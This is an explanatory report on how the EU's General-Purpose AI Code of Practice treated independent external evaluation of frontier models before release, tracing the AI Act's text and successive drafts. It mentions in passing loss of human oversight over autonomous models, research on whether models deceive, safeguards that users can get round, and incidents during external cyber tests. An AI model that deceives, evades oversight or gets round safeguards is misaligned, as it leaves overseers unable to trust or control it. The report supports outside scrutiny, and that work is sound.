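# Independent external evaluation of frontier models in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

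## What the AI Act requires and what external evaluation involves

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Part of that chapter covers independent external evaluation, in which qualified people from outside the company test what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. During drafting, safety researchers and AI companies disagreed over whether such tests should be compulsory before a model's release.

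A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market, and a signatory is a provider that has signed the Code. The AI Office is the body within the Commission that supervises these models.

### The duties and the models they cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional obligations. The Act uses this term for risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

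Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that arise from the model's development, sale or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft. The article contains no rule on who carries out the evaluation, and this omission led to the dispute over external testing.

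Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", as shown by technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold at roughly 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ is about 1.02 × 10²⁵.

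A provider can rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The European Commission also accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of their reach, or because of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

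The number of models in the class matters for external evaluation because each is a candidate for outside testing and qualified testers are scarce. In July 2025 CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the class. Less than a year later, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

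### What signing changes

For most products, the EU fills in the details of a law through harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Writing them takes years, but the duties for general-purpose models were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and the science of testing such models was young. Laura Caroli explained in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, that legislators therefore chose a quicker route in Article 56, by having providers, independent experts and civil society develop a code together.

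Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only harmonised standards give a provider a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators will assume it complies with the Act. CSET overstated the Code's benefit by saying that following it also gives a company this presumption. CSIS noted the distinction but expected the practical effect to be similar.

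In its *General FAQ* on signing, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and refers to "increased trust" in them. A provider can sign or withdraw at any time. It can also leave out a chapter, but then it loses the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as one that does. It must show by other adequate means that it meets them, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. A provision on external evaluation in the Code therefore has some effect even on companies that have not signed, since they may omit outside testing but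 should expect to explain what they do instead.

Article 56 of the Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given it "general validity" across the Union. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph in July 2026 and removed the power of approval. Under the new wording, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking utmost account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the result.

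The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, and the deadline for models already on the market before the duties began is 2 August 2027.

### Internal or independent external testing

*Recital 114* is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to specifying who should test models. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Under this one, providers should perform the necessary model evaluations, in particular before a model first goes on the market, and should conduct and document adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

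One can read these words as leaving the choice to the provider. "Or" makes internal and external testing both acceptable, and "as appropriate" lets the provider pick whichever suits its model. On this reading, a provider whose competent in-house team tests thoroughly and keeps good records has done everything the law requires.

One can also read "as appropriate" as a condition that somebody other than the provider may check. Internal testing alone is plainly not appropriate in some cases. The company may lack the expertise, as with nuclear weapons, where governments hold much of the relevant knowledge. Or so much money may depend on a launch date that no outsider would trust the company's own verdict. On this reading, the provider must bring in outsiders in such cases, and the "or" only reflects that other cases are different. Supporters of compulsory external evaluation built on this interpretation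 in early 2025.

The grammar allows both readings. The choice-based reading gives "or" its ordinary meaning but makes "as appropriate" nearly redundant, since a provider free to choose hardly needs the qualification. The duty-based reading gives the qualification a purpose but infers an obligation that the phrase never states. Even the duty-based reading would not require outsiders to test every model, because "as appropriate" implies exceptions.

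A recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty on its own, and Article 55 does not mention outside testers. The European Commission can publish its interpretation of the Act and base its enforcement on it, but the *General FAQ* on its guidelines acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act therefore allowed the Code's drafters to require external evaluation but did not clearly oblige them to.

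### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People who call for "independent scrutiny" of AI models may mean quite different activities. Suppose a provider claims that its new model gives a beginner no real help in making a biological weapon.

In an external evaluation, an outside evaluator gets access to the model, tests it with their own questions and tasks, and forms their own view of what it can do. OpenAI calls these "third party assessments", and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them as evaluations of frontier models to confirm or add evidence to the company's safety claims.

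In an outside review of evidence, the reviewer reads the provider's test results and reasoning and judges whether they support its conclusion. This includes checking whether the test questions were hard enough and whether the provider tried seriously to get the best performance out of the model. Under the Code, the natural document to review is the Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. A good reviewer can find flaws in the argument but cannot discover a capability that nobody has tested for.

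An audit of procedures checks whether a provider followed its own rules, for example whether it ran the tests before release, whether the responsible people signed off, and whether staff could raise concerns. The Code requires each signatory to write such rules down in a Safety and Security Framework. A provider could pass this audit with a weak test if its framework prescribed that test and staff ran it on time.

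Strictly speaking, external evaluation means only testing by outsiders, not review or audit. These are easy to confuse because the drafts of the Code use the term external "assessors", which could also describe reviewers or auditors. Testing places a greater burden on the provider, because reviewers and auditors can do much of their work from documents, while testers need access to the model itself, usually in the last weeks before launch, when the provider is most worried about leaks and delay.

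### How an outside test before release works

An external evaluation starts with a contract between the developer and the evaluator. It sets out which risks the evaluator will examine, which version of the model it will get and for how long, who pays, what must stay confidential, and what the evaluator may publish. For tests of hacking ability, the two must also agree on safety precautions. After incidents during external cyber tests in 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope with testers, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolating the test environment.

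The provider then gives the evaluator access to the model. Often the evaluator sends prompts and receives answers much as a paying customer would, though evaluators often ask for more. One common request is a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The evaluator learns little about a model's ability from a refusal, since the model may still hold the knowledge and a determined user may find a way round the refusal. If the provider continues training the model after the test, the findings no longer exactly describe the model on sale.

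To design the test, the evaluator has to turn a broad worry into something measurable. For cyberattacks, it might build a simulated company network and record whether the model, working alone, reaches a protected file. For biological weapons, it might run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a related but harmless task with and without the model's help. Such designs have become more elaborate. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. To test a model that acts over many steps, somebody has to build the tools, files and working environment it needs. A careful evaluator also decides beforehand which result would be cause for concern.

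Evaluators then run each test repeatedly, because models answer with some randomness and one attempt proves little. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, ten attempts have just under a 10% chance of revealing the ability, and it takes about 300 to raise that to 95%. This is one reason evaluators ask for more time and more queries. They also have to read the transcripts, because a failure may come from a broken tool and a success from an answer that leaked into the training data. A negative result therefore shows only that a particular team, with the access and time it had, did not get the model to do the task.

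The evaluator then writes up its methods, results and limitations. The provider usually reviews the text first to correct errors and remove confidential or dangerous details. The public may get a shortened version or nothing. Under the Code, the evaluator's findings also go in the Model Report.

The provider decides whether to release a model. A signatory compares its estimate of each risk with levels it defined in advance, and should go ahead only if all risks are acceptable. But CSET pointed out that providers decide for themselves what level is acceptable. Article 55 does not let an outside evaluator veto a release, so an alarming report stops a launch only if the provider acts on it or the Commission, which has its own powers to evaluate models, intervenes.

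### Voluntary testing and the start of drafting

Outside testing existed well before the Code. In answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, had tested GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they had access to successive snapshots of the model over several months. OpenAI also named the government-run US and UK AI Safety Institutes and two independent organisations: METR, which measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies whether they deceive. In December 2024, OpenAI invited more safety researchers to apply for access to its next models in *Early access for safety testing*.

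These are a company's descriptions of its own practice, and the number of testers is little evidence of how free they were or whether their findings changed anything. The descriptions do establish that outside testing before release was feasible, at least for a large provider that wanted it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, also included external evaluation. All of this was voluntary, and no EU rule then in application prevented a provider from choosing its testers, shortening their time or dropping the practice for its next model.

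The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's working groups had to decide whether to require this practice. They were independent experts whom the European Commission had appointed from academia, industry and policymaking. About 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second in December. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the original deadline of 2 May.

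## November and December 2024: the first two drafts

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code changed their position on outside testing within five weeks. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) expected independent experts to test models with systemic risk before release, but did not specify how much testing was needed or who should do it. In the second draft, they asked for outside assessment only of particular risks, depending on what the provider could prove and how much its own staff knew.

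### Measure 17

The drafters released the 36-page first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. They described it as light in detail. It consisted of Measures, which stated general commitments, and Sub-Measures, which explained them in more detail. Key performance indicators were to show whether a signatory had kept its commitments, but the drafters had not yet written any for external evaluation. Where they were undecided, they put open questions in boxes.

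Under Measure 17, signatories would let independent experts assess their models' risks and safeguards throughout each model's life. The assessment might include tests of the model's capabilities, a review of the evidence the provider had collected, or a review of the Safety and Security Framework and the Safety and Security Report (an early version of the Model Report). Under Measure 17 alone, a provider could have chosen a review of documents instead of a test.

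Sub-Measure 17.1 removed that choice for the period before release. Signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", following AI Office guidance where it existed. The drafters named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of testers. The testing was meant to assess risks and safeguards more accurately and to give people outside the company some assurance. Experts might also review parts of the provider's evidence, but only in addition to testing. Sub-Measure 17.2 covered testing after release.

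The requirement covered all models with systemic risk, with no exception for a model that resembled an older one or for a provider that could not find a tester. But it set no minimum for what counted as "sufficient", so one provider could have claimed to comply after a professor had spent a weekend with the model, while another might have thought it needed a team of twenty for three months.

Measure 17 also applied only "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". Each provider would define its own severity tiers, or levels of danger, including at least one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. A provider could therefore have argued that a model in its lower tiers needed little or no outside testing.

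The phrase "as appropriate" in Measure 17 could be read as allowing no testing or as varying only the amount, and the first reading is weaker. The drafters repeated the phrase in Sub-Measure 17.2, on testing after release, but left it out of Sub-Measure 17.1, which suggests that they wanted some testing of every model before release. However, a Sub-Measure explains how to satisfy its Measure, so it would be odd for it to demand more than the Measure does. Neither reading is certain, and a signatory would have had to guess which one the AI Office preferred.

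Other parts of the draft also suggest that outside involvement should grow with the severity of the risk. In general, evaluators could be "internal or external" if they were qualified to assess the risk. Qualified third parties would validate key results, especially at high severity tiers. The review of the Safety and Security Report could be internal, but would be external at higher severity levels.

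In the November preamble to the rules for models with systemic risk, the drafters also wrote that detailed risk assessment mattered most where a model was likely to present substantial risk, where its capabilities were uncertain, or where the provider lacked relevant expertise. It mattered less where there was good reason to believe that a new model would have the same capabilities as models that companies had already deployed safely. These were general remarks on proportionality, but in December the drafters turned the points about expertise and similar models into conditions for external assessment.

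*EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, called the external tests a new feature that the AI Act did not yet provide for. It said the AI Office and third parties would carry out the tests, a slight overstatement, because the draft named both only as examples. The author also doubted whether the AI Office had the necessary expertise, and pointed out that testers would learn a lot about a provider's technology and would have to keep it confidential.

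The article also made the wording matter more, because the Commission could at that time still give the Code general validity. In the author's own interpretation, this would have given the external tests the force of law, so a provider had a reason to contest Sub-Measure 17.1 even if it never intended to sign.

### What the drafters asked

The drafters left most of the difficult points as open questions. They asked when an outside assessment before deployment was appropriate, and when it would be unnecessary or even counterproductive. They asked the same about assessments of safeguards. They also asked whether outsiders should be involved repeatedly, starting before or during training, since a team that first sees a finished model shortly before launch has little time to find problems.

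The drafters also wanted to know how to adjust an assessment to the size and kind of risk. They listed what might vary: information security, depth of access to the model and its documentation, the scope of testing, the time available, expertise, and transparency. These are largely the terms of an evaluation contract, and the draft left all of them open.

The drafters had written that signatories "will ensure" testing, but they did not yet know who would be able to do it. Under Sub-Measure 17.1, they asked who counted as an appropriate third-party evaluator and how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". They also asked whether the AI Office could help providers, especially small and medium-sized ones, to get an independent assessment.

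### Responses to the first draft

The AI Office collected comments through a long online survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). For each Measure and Sub-Measure, respondents could choose one of four ratings, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could also explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. Each organisation could respond once. Answers on Measure 17 were limited to 500 characters each, roughly 80 words, while answers on transparency could run to 2,000 characters.

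The AI Office received 354 submissions but promised to keep them confidential, so there is no public count of how many respondents rejected Measure 17 or wanted it tightened. The few published responses are not a representative sample.

In one published response, the trade association ACT (The App Association) argued on behalf of small and medium-sized firms. It wrote that whether independent audits and testing are necessary, preferable or unnecessary depends on the AI's intended uses and foreseeable risks. It said independent audits can be prohibitively expensive for small firms, so it asked the drafters to clarify that a company could adhere to the Code without them.

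The drafters had asked when outside assessment was appropriate, and the association named higher-risk uses and sectors whose markets already required testing and certification. It accepted that experts might need to be involved repeatedly over a model's life, depending on the case. It also warned that the Code was about to create a "compliance market" for independent auditors, and asked the AI Office not to endorse specific auditors or testers.

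The cost argument has limited force here because Measure 17 applied only to models with systemic risk, which the drafters assumed only a few companies would provide. A small firm building an app on somebody else's model would not have had to commission a test. The association also tied the need for testing to a product's intended use, which works for a medical device but less well for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything. Its warning about a compliance market is harder to dismiss, because providers would have to buy outside assessments if the Code made them compulsory, and in late 2024 few organisations could sell them.

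Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, also commented on the draft in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*. They did not discuss Measure 17, but they proposed that developers measure systemic risk as marginal risk, meaning the risk that a new model adds to the baseline of currently available models. A condition in the second draft resembles this proposal. Brundage and Ball admitted that somebody would still have to specify what counts as a currently available model and when two models are similar enough.

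Brundage and Ball criticized the lighter treatment for models that resemble safely deployed ones. Under the preamble, the first company to reach a new level of capability would have to take extensive precautions, while a company that released a similar model later could do less. They objected that the first company's precautions might be the reason its model had caused no harm. Suppose company A's model can explain how to attack a power grid, but A has trained it to refuse and monitors its users. Company B then releases a model with the same knowledge and no monitoring. The fact that A's model has caused no harm does not show that B's model is safe, even though their capabilities are similar.

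### Measure 16.1 in the second draft

The second draft followed on 19 December, three weeks after the survey closed, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet reached them, but they had thoroughly rewritten the passage on external evaluation. The first draft's Measures became Commitments and its Sub-Measures became Measures, so Measure 17 became Commitment 16 and Sub-Measure 17.1 became Measure 16.1.

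Under Commitment 16, signatories would still enable "sufficient" external assessments "as appropriate". Measure 16.1 specified that, before a model went on the EU market, signatories would have qualified external assessors carry out "relevant parts of risk assessment", but only for certain risks.

A signatory would begin by identifying the systemic risks of its model. It had to include five that the drafters had selected:

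- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale, harmful manipulation, for example of elections
- large-scale, illegal discrimination
- loss of human oversight over powerful autonomous models

The signatory would then consider each risk separately. It owed an external assessment of a risk if at least one of two conditions held.

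The added-risk condition was met if the provider could not give sufficient evidence that the model posed no more risk than models with systemic risk already on the EU market. The drafters mentioned new capabilities and different safeguards as reasons such evidence might be missing. Being "similar" to a model already on the market, as Commitment 10 defined the word, would count as evidence.

The expertise condition was met if the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk properly. The drafters gave the example of an assessment that requires sensitive information relevant to national security.

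The rule would have required an external assessment of a risk unless the provider had both sufficient evidence that its model added no risk and the knowledge to assess the risk itself. A company with an excellent in-house team would therefore still have needed external assessors if its model could do something dangerous that no model on the market could do.

This settled the argument over Recital 114 for the purposes of the draft. The drafters wrote that the conditions were in line with their interpretation of the recital, which amounts to reading it as a duty with exceptions.

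If a condition was met, the provider had to search in good faith for a qualified assessor, which included starting the search early and giving the assessor early notice once it had found one. If the search failed, the provider could rely on its own assessment but had to justify the lack of an external one in the Model Report. The provider also had to explain in the report whether the conditions had been met, even if it considered itself exempt.

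### One model and three risks

The drafters included a decision tree to show how the conditions fit together. The invented case below follows the same steps. A provider is about to release a new model in the EU and has identified all five selected risks. Three of them are enough to show the possible outcomes.

| Risk | Evidence that the model adds no risk? | Enough expertise and information? | Qualified assessor found? | Outcome |
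|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes | No search needed | Internal assessment, with reasons in the Model Report |
| Cyber offence | No | Yes | Yes | External assessment before release |
| Nuclear weapons (part of the weapons category) | Yes | No | No | Internal assessment, with a justification in the Model Report |

The provider has run a study of manipulation in which the new model changed people's opinions about as much as two models already on sale. The new model's safeguards are at least as strong as theirs, and the provider employs social scientists who know how to run such a study. Neither condition holds, so the provider assesses the manipulation risk itself and explains why in the Model Report.

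In cyber offence tests, the new model breaks into networks that no model on the market could break into. The provider cannot show that the model adds no risk, so it hires an outside firm, even though it has forty security engineers, more than most evaluators have. The firm finds that users can get round the safeguards with moderate effort and recommends postponing the launch by a month. The provider must consider this when deciding on the release. If it thinks the firm is wrong, it can release the model on the planned date and state its disagreement in the Model Report.

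The model does no better than its predecessors on questions about nuclear weapons drawn from public sources. But nobody at the provider has the security clearance to know which answers would help someone build a bomb, so the expertise condition is met. The provider starts looking for an assessor six months before launch, but the only suitable government laboratory has no capacity. The provider writes this down, does its own assessment and releases the model.

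The nuclear case shows a weakness in the fallback. The provider had to get an external assessment because it could not judge the risk, yet it judged the risk itself when it could not find an assessor. When assessors are scarce, internal assessment is a reasonable substitute only if the company knows the field well. For cases where it does not, the drafters could have asked for a delay, stronger safeguards or notice to the AI Office, but they asked only for a justification in Measure 16.1.

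### Who could assess, and on what terms

All groups of respondents had asked for more detail on what made an external assessor adequate. Under the second draft, assessors could be the AI Office, other government bodies or private organisations. Either the AI Office had to have recognised them, or they had to meet four criteria:

- significant expertise in the risk they were assessing
- technical skill and experience in evaluating models, where relevant
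- information security good enough for the access they received
- sufficient independence from the provider, with safeguards such as contract terms that protect the impartiality of the results, and a policy on conflicts of interest

A provider had to use these criteria to justify its choice of assessor in the Model Report, unless the AI Office had already recognised the assessor. The App Association, however, had asked that the AI Office not endorse particular testers.

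The words "where relevant" in the criterion on technical skill show that an external assessor would not always test the model. "Relevant parts of risk assessment" could also mean analysing how a risk might arise, or judging whether the evidence showed that it was at an acceptable level. In the nuclear example, a retired weapons scientist might have given an opinion on the provider's test results without using the model. Sub-Measure 17.1 had specified "testing", so the second draft was looser. The drafters still referred to "external testing" when they explained the change, so they may not have intended the difference.

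The second draft gave assessors who tested a model more support and protection than the first had. They were to get sufficient access, information about the model, time and resources. Providers would not retain the experiments, which would make it harder to train a later model on the test questions. Assessors had to be able to report their results independently, and providers had to guarantee not to retaliate, for example by cutting off access after an unwelcome finding.

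The findings and any disagreement went into the Model Report, so the AI Office had both opinions in one document. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage questioned this approach, arguing that no assessor is a "one stop shop" because the most capable ones claim expertise in only one area or a few. An assessor who recommends for or against a release will often exceed that expertise, since the decision involves many considerations the assessor does not know about. He feared that companies would spend time answering misguided recommendations. He thought assessors should state their conclusions on the risk they know and leave the overall decision to the company.

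His point holds for recommendations on release but is weaker for conclusions about a particular risk, and he accepted that responding to those may sometimes make sense. A provider could also have met the draft's requirement with a paragraph. But because the duty covered "any recommendations or conclusions", the provider would have had to respond even to an opinion on something the assessor knew little about.

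Brundage welcomed the decision to allow assessors from outside the EU. He also thought that large companies could cope with the rules on systemic risk as a whole. He estimated that a company already taking reasonable steps on safety would need to add at most one programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply. The exception was an indicator on engineering hours, which he thought would take far more staff. This is one former insider's guess, and he gave no figure for assessors' fees.

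### Why the drafters changed the text

The drafters explained their reasons directly below Measure 16.1. Some respondents had called for stricter requirements than those in the first draft, and others had argued that external assessment should be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular had said that there were too few established assessors for a strict mandate and that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime".

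In a pre-approval regime, a company may not sell its product until an authority permits it, as with new medicines. The AI Act contains no such regime for general-purpose models, but the providers feared that one might arise in practice. If the Code required an outside test before every release, a company would have to wait for the evaluator to finish and might find it very hard to launch a model after a negative verdict.

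Some provisions of the first draft made this fear understandable. Signatories were to describe in their frameworks when decisions on development or deployment would need input, or even authorisation, from outside actors, including the AI Office. The App Association objected that the AI Act does not require such a step. The drafters also wanted signatories to send their Safety and Security Reports to the AI Office before making the decisions the reports supported, in particular before putting a new model on the market.

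The second draft responded with conditions that limited external assessment to specific cases and a fallback that kept a shortage of assessors from blocking a release. The Model Report, including the assessment, was due only at deployment. Providers could still disagree with an assessor's recommendations. The draft also left room for countries to recognise each other's assessments, so that a test by a British or American government institute might satisfy the Code if the institute met the criteria and followed the Code's standards for risk assessment.

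With these changes, it is hard to call Measure 16.1 a pre-approval regime. An assessor could not stop a release, and the AI Office would not receive the report early enough to stop one either. External assessment had to take place before launch and could still delay it, but a provider that started early could plan for this. Respondents who wanted compulsory testing lost the general requirement, though they kept a duty for new and dangerous capabilities and gained better conditions for testers.

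### How much discretion the conditions left

The first draft gave providers discretion by leaving words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" undefined, while the second relied on providers' own judgements, which they had to write down. This was an improvement for the AI Office, which could at least read the reasoning and question it, although it saw the judgements only when the model came out.

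The added-risk condition was the stricter of the two. It put the burden of proof on the provider, so uncertainty counted in favour of an external assessment. It would also have been hard to avoid after a clear, large improvement in capability. For example, a provider that advertised its new model as the best in the world at programming would have found it hard to argue that the model was no better at finding software vulnerabilities.

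But the company could have argued that better safeguards made up for the greater ability, because the condition concerned the model's risk and the drafters themselves listed safeguards among the things that could make a difference. Suppose a new model is twice as good at hacking, and the provider says its new filter blocks twice as many harmful requests. An outsider ought to test whether the filter works, but no outside test was required if the provider's own evidence for it was "sufficient".

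The choice of baseline gave providers further room. In the first draft's preamble, the baseline was models that companies had deployed safely, with adequate safeguards and no significant harm. Measure 16.1 referred only to models "already on the EU market", and left the details of similarity to Commitment 10. On this wording alone, a provider could compare its model with a competitor's dangerous model that no outsider had examined. A difference in safeguards could defeat the comparison, which partly answered Brundage and Ball's objection about the first company's precautions, but that company might still have taken too few.

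A moving baseline can also hide gradual change. If each model in a series carried 5% more risk than the one before, and the providers' tests were too coarse to detect a 5% difference, every model would look no riskier than its predecessor. After ten such increases, the risk would have grown by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), but the added-risk condition would never have required an external assessment.

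The expertise condition depended even more on the provider's honesty, because a company would have had to tell its regulator in writing that it did not understand a risk of its own product. Few companies like to admit this, and those that understand a risk least may not realize what they are missing. The condition was fairly clear where the missing knowledge was a state secret, since a company knows whether its staff have security clearance. But there is no agreed standard of competence on manipulation or loss of oversight, so almost any provider with a safety team could have claimed to know enough about those risks.

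The drafters did not say how long a good-faith search for assessors should last, how many assessors a provider had to approach or what price it could refuse to pay. They proposed six performance indicators for Measure 16.2, on testing after release, but none for Measure 16.1. They cautioned that a missing indicator might only reflect a lack of time, and they invited further comments until 15 January 2025.

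## March 2025: the third draft

The European Commission published the third draft on 11 March 2025, after 336 respondents had commented on the second. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) made external assessment the default for every model with systemic risk and specified which models were exempt. Comments closed on 30 March.

### What Measure II.11.1 required

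From 2 November 2025, a signatory would need independent external assessors to examine each model before it went on the market. The assessors would have to carry out risk assessments, "including model evaluations", for every systemic risk the signatory had identified. The glossary defined "including" as introducing a minimum. A signatory could therefore no longer comply by only asking an expert for an opinion on tests it had run itself, as the second draft's looser wording had perhaps allowed.

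The drafters also cut the list of risks that every signatory had to assess from five to four, moving illegal discrimination to a longer list of risks for signatories to consider.

As before, the AI Office could recognise assessors, and those it had not recognised had to meet much the same criteria for expertise, technical skill and information security. The rule on independence became stricter, because the second draft had asked only for "sufficient" independence, while the third required an assessor to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The drafters did not say whether a fee creates financial dependence. One contract among many probably does not, but a small firm that earned 80% of its income from a single provider would have struggled to meet the definition.

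Assessors who needed access to commercially confidential information also had to agree to protect it. The draft explicitly allowed a provider to turn down anyone who refused, even if this left it with no qualified assessor.

The third draft responded to complaints that "sufficient" time and access meant little. Measure II.4.11, which covered both internal and external teams, suggested that 20 business days would be enough for most risks and test methods. Depending on the test, a team might need to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), read its written reasoning, or use a version without safeguards. Several members of each team had to hold a relevant doctorate, have relevant publications, have developed a published or widely used evaluation, or have three years' experience in the field. The signatory was to give the lowest level of access that still allowed rigorous testing.

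The second draft required providers to promise not to retaliate against assessors who examined a model before release. Under Measure II.11.2 of the third draft, providers had to make that promise only to researchers who tested a model after release.

### Two exceptions

The drafters wrote in their overview of the commitments that a signatory needed external assessment unless its model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". This is a little misleading, because both exceptions in the Measure depend on how the model compares with an earlier one, not on how dangerous it is in absolute terms.

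A provider could skip external assessment for a "safely derived" model. Such a model was made directly from an earlier one, for example by fine-tuning or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The earlier model had to be on the market, to have gone through the Code's risk process and met the criteria for acceptable risk, and to have no known material flaws. The new model could not score higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general capability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider also had to have made no changes that it expected to increase dangerous capabilities or weaken safeguards, and to foresee no new way for the model to cause large-scale harm.

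The drafters wrote the definition of similar models mainly so that providers would not have to repeat the same tests on every version of a model. They warned that too broad a definition would open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

A provider could also skip external assessment if its model was "similarly safe as or safer than" another model with systemic risk, whether or not it had built one from the other. For this, all of the following had to be true:

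- the provider foresaw no new or different risk scenarios
- the new model's scores were all lower or equal on state-of-the-art benchmarks for the relevant capabilities and risks, or on other state-of-the-art assessments
- the new model had no additional modalities (such as speech or images), capabilities or affordances (such as access to tools)
- there was no other reason to believe that it posed a greater risk

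The reference model, the one used for comparison, had to be on the market and free of known material flaws. It also had to have gone through the Code's risk process and met the criteria for acceptable risk, unless it was released before 2 May 2025, when the Code was originally due. The provider needed enough insight into the reference model's safeguards, architecture, capabilities and risks. The drafters assumed that providers had this insight into their own models and into fully open-source ones, whose training data, code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are all public.

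This last condition made it hard to use a competitor's dangerous model for the comparison, as the second draft had perhaps allowed, because outsiders usually know too little about a closed model. The assumption did not apply to downloadable models with secret training data either.

The criteria for the comparison were in places stricter than the drafters may have intended. If a provider added speech to a model and changed nothing else, the new version would have an additional modality. On a literal reading, the provider would then need an external assessment of every identified risk, including the risk of nuclear weapons, which speech hardly affects.

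The rule on scores causes a statistical problem, because benchmark results contain some randomness. If a new model is exactly as capable as an older one and the noise on each of ten benchmarks is independent, the chance that the new model never scores higher is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The drafters allowed a margin of error for safely derived models but did not mention one for this rule. Without a margin, hardly any model would qualify on benchmarks alone, but adding one could again let risk rise gradually and unnoticed over a series of models, as under the second draft.

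A more serious gap was that the drafters did not require outside testing of the reference model. Any model released before 2 May 2025 could serve as the reference if it had no known flaws, and a flaw is less likely to be known if nobody independent has looked for it.

### The grace period and the fallback

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary of 14 March, mentioned a grace period to November 2025, which the draft's text confirms. The duties for general-purpose models were to apply from 2 August 2025, but Measure II.11.1 began "As of 2 November 2025", so signatories had three more months before they needed external assessors. The drafters explained that stakeholders still doubted whether there were enough capable evaluators, and that the delay gave providers time to find one.

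The grace period applied only to external assessment before release. A signatory that launched a model in September 2025 would still have had to assess the model's risks internally and write a Model Report. It could also have used that model as a reference later, provided the model had gone through the Code's process and met the other conditions. A model released in those three months could have exempted its successors from external assessment without having been externally assessed itself.

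Under the third draft, from the end of November a provider that needed an assessor would have to make its best efforts to find one. Examples of such efforts were searching early, notifying suitable candidates early and keeping a transparent call public for at least two weeks. The second draft had asked only for a search in good faith.

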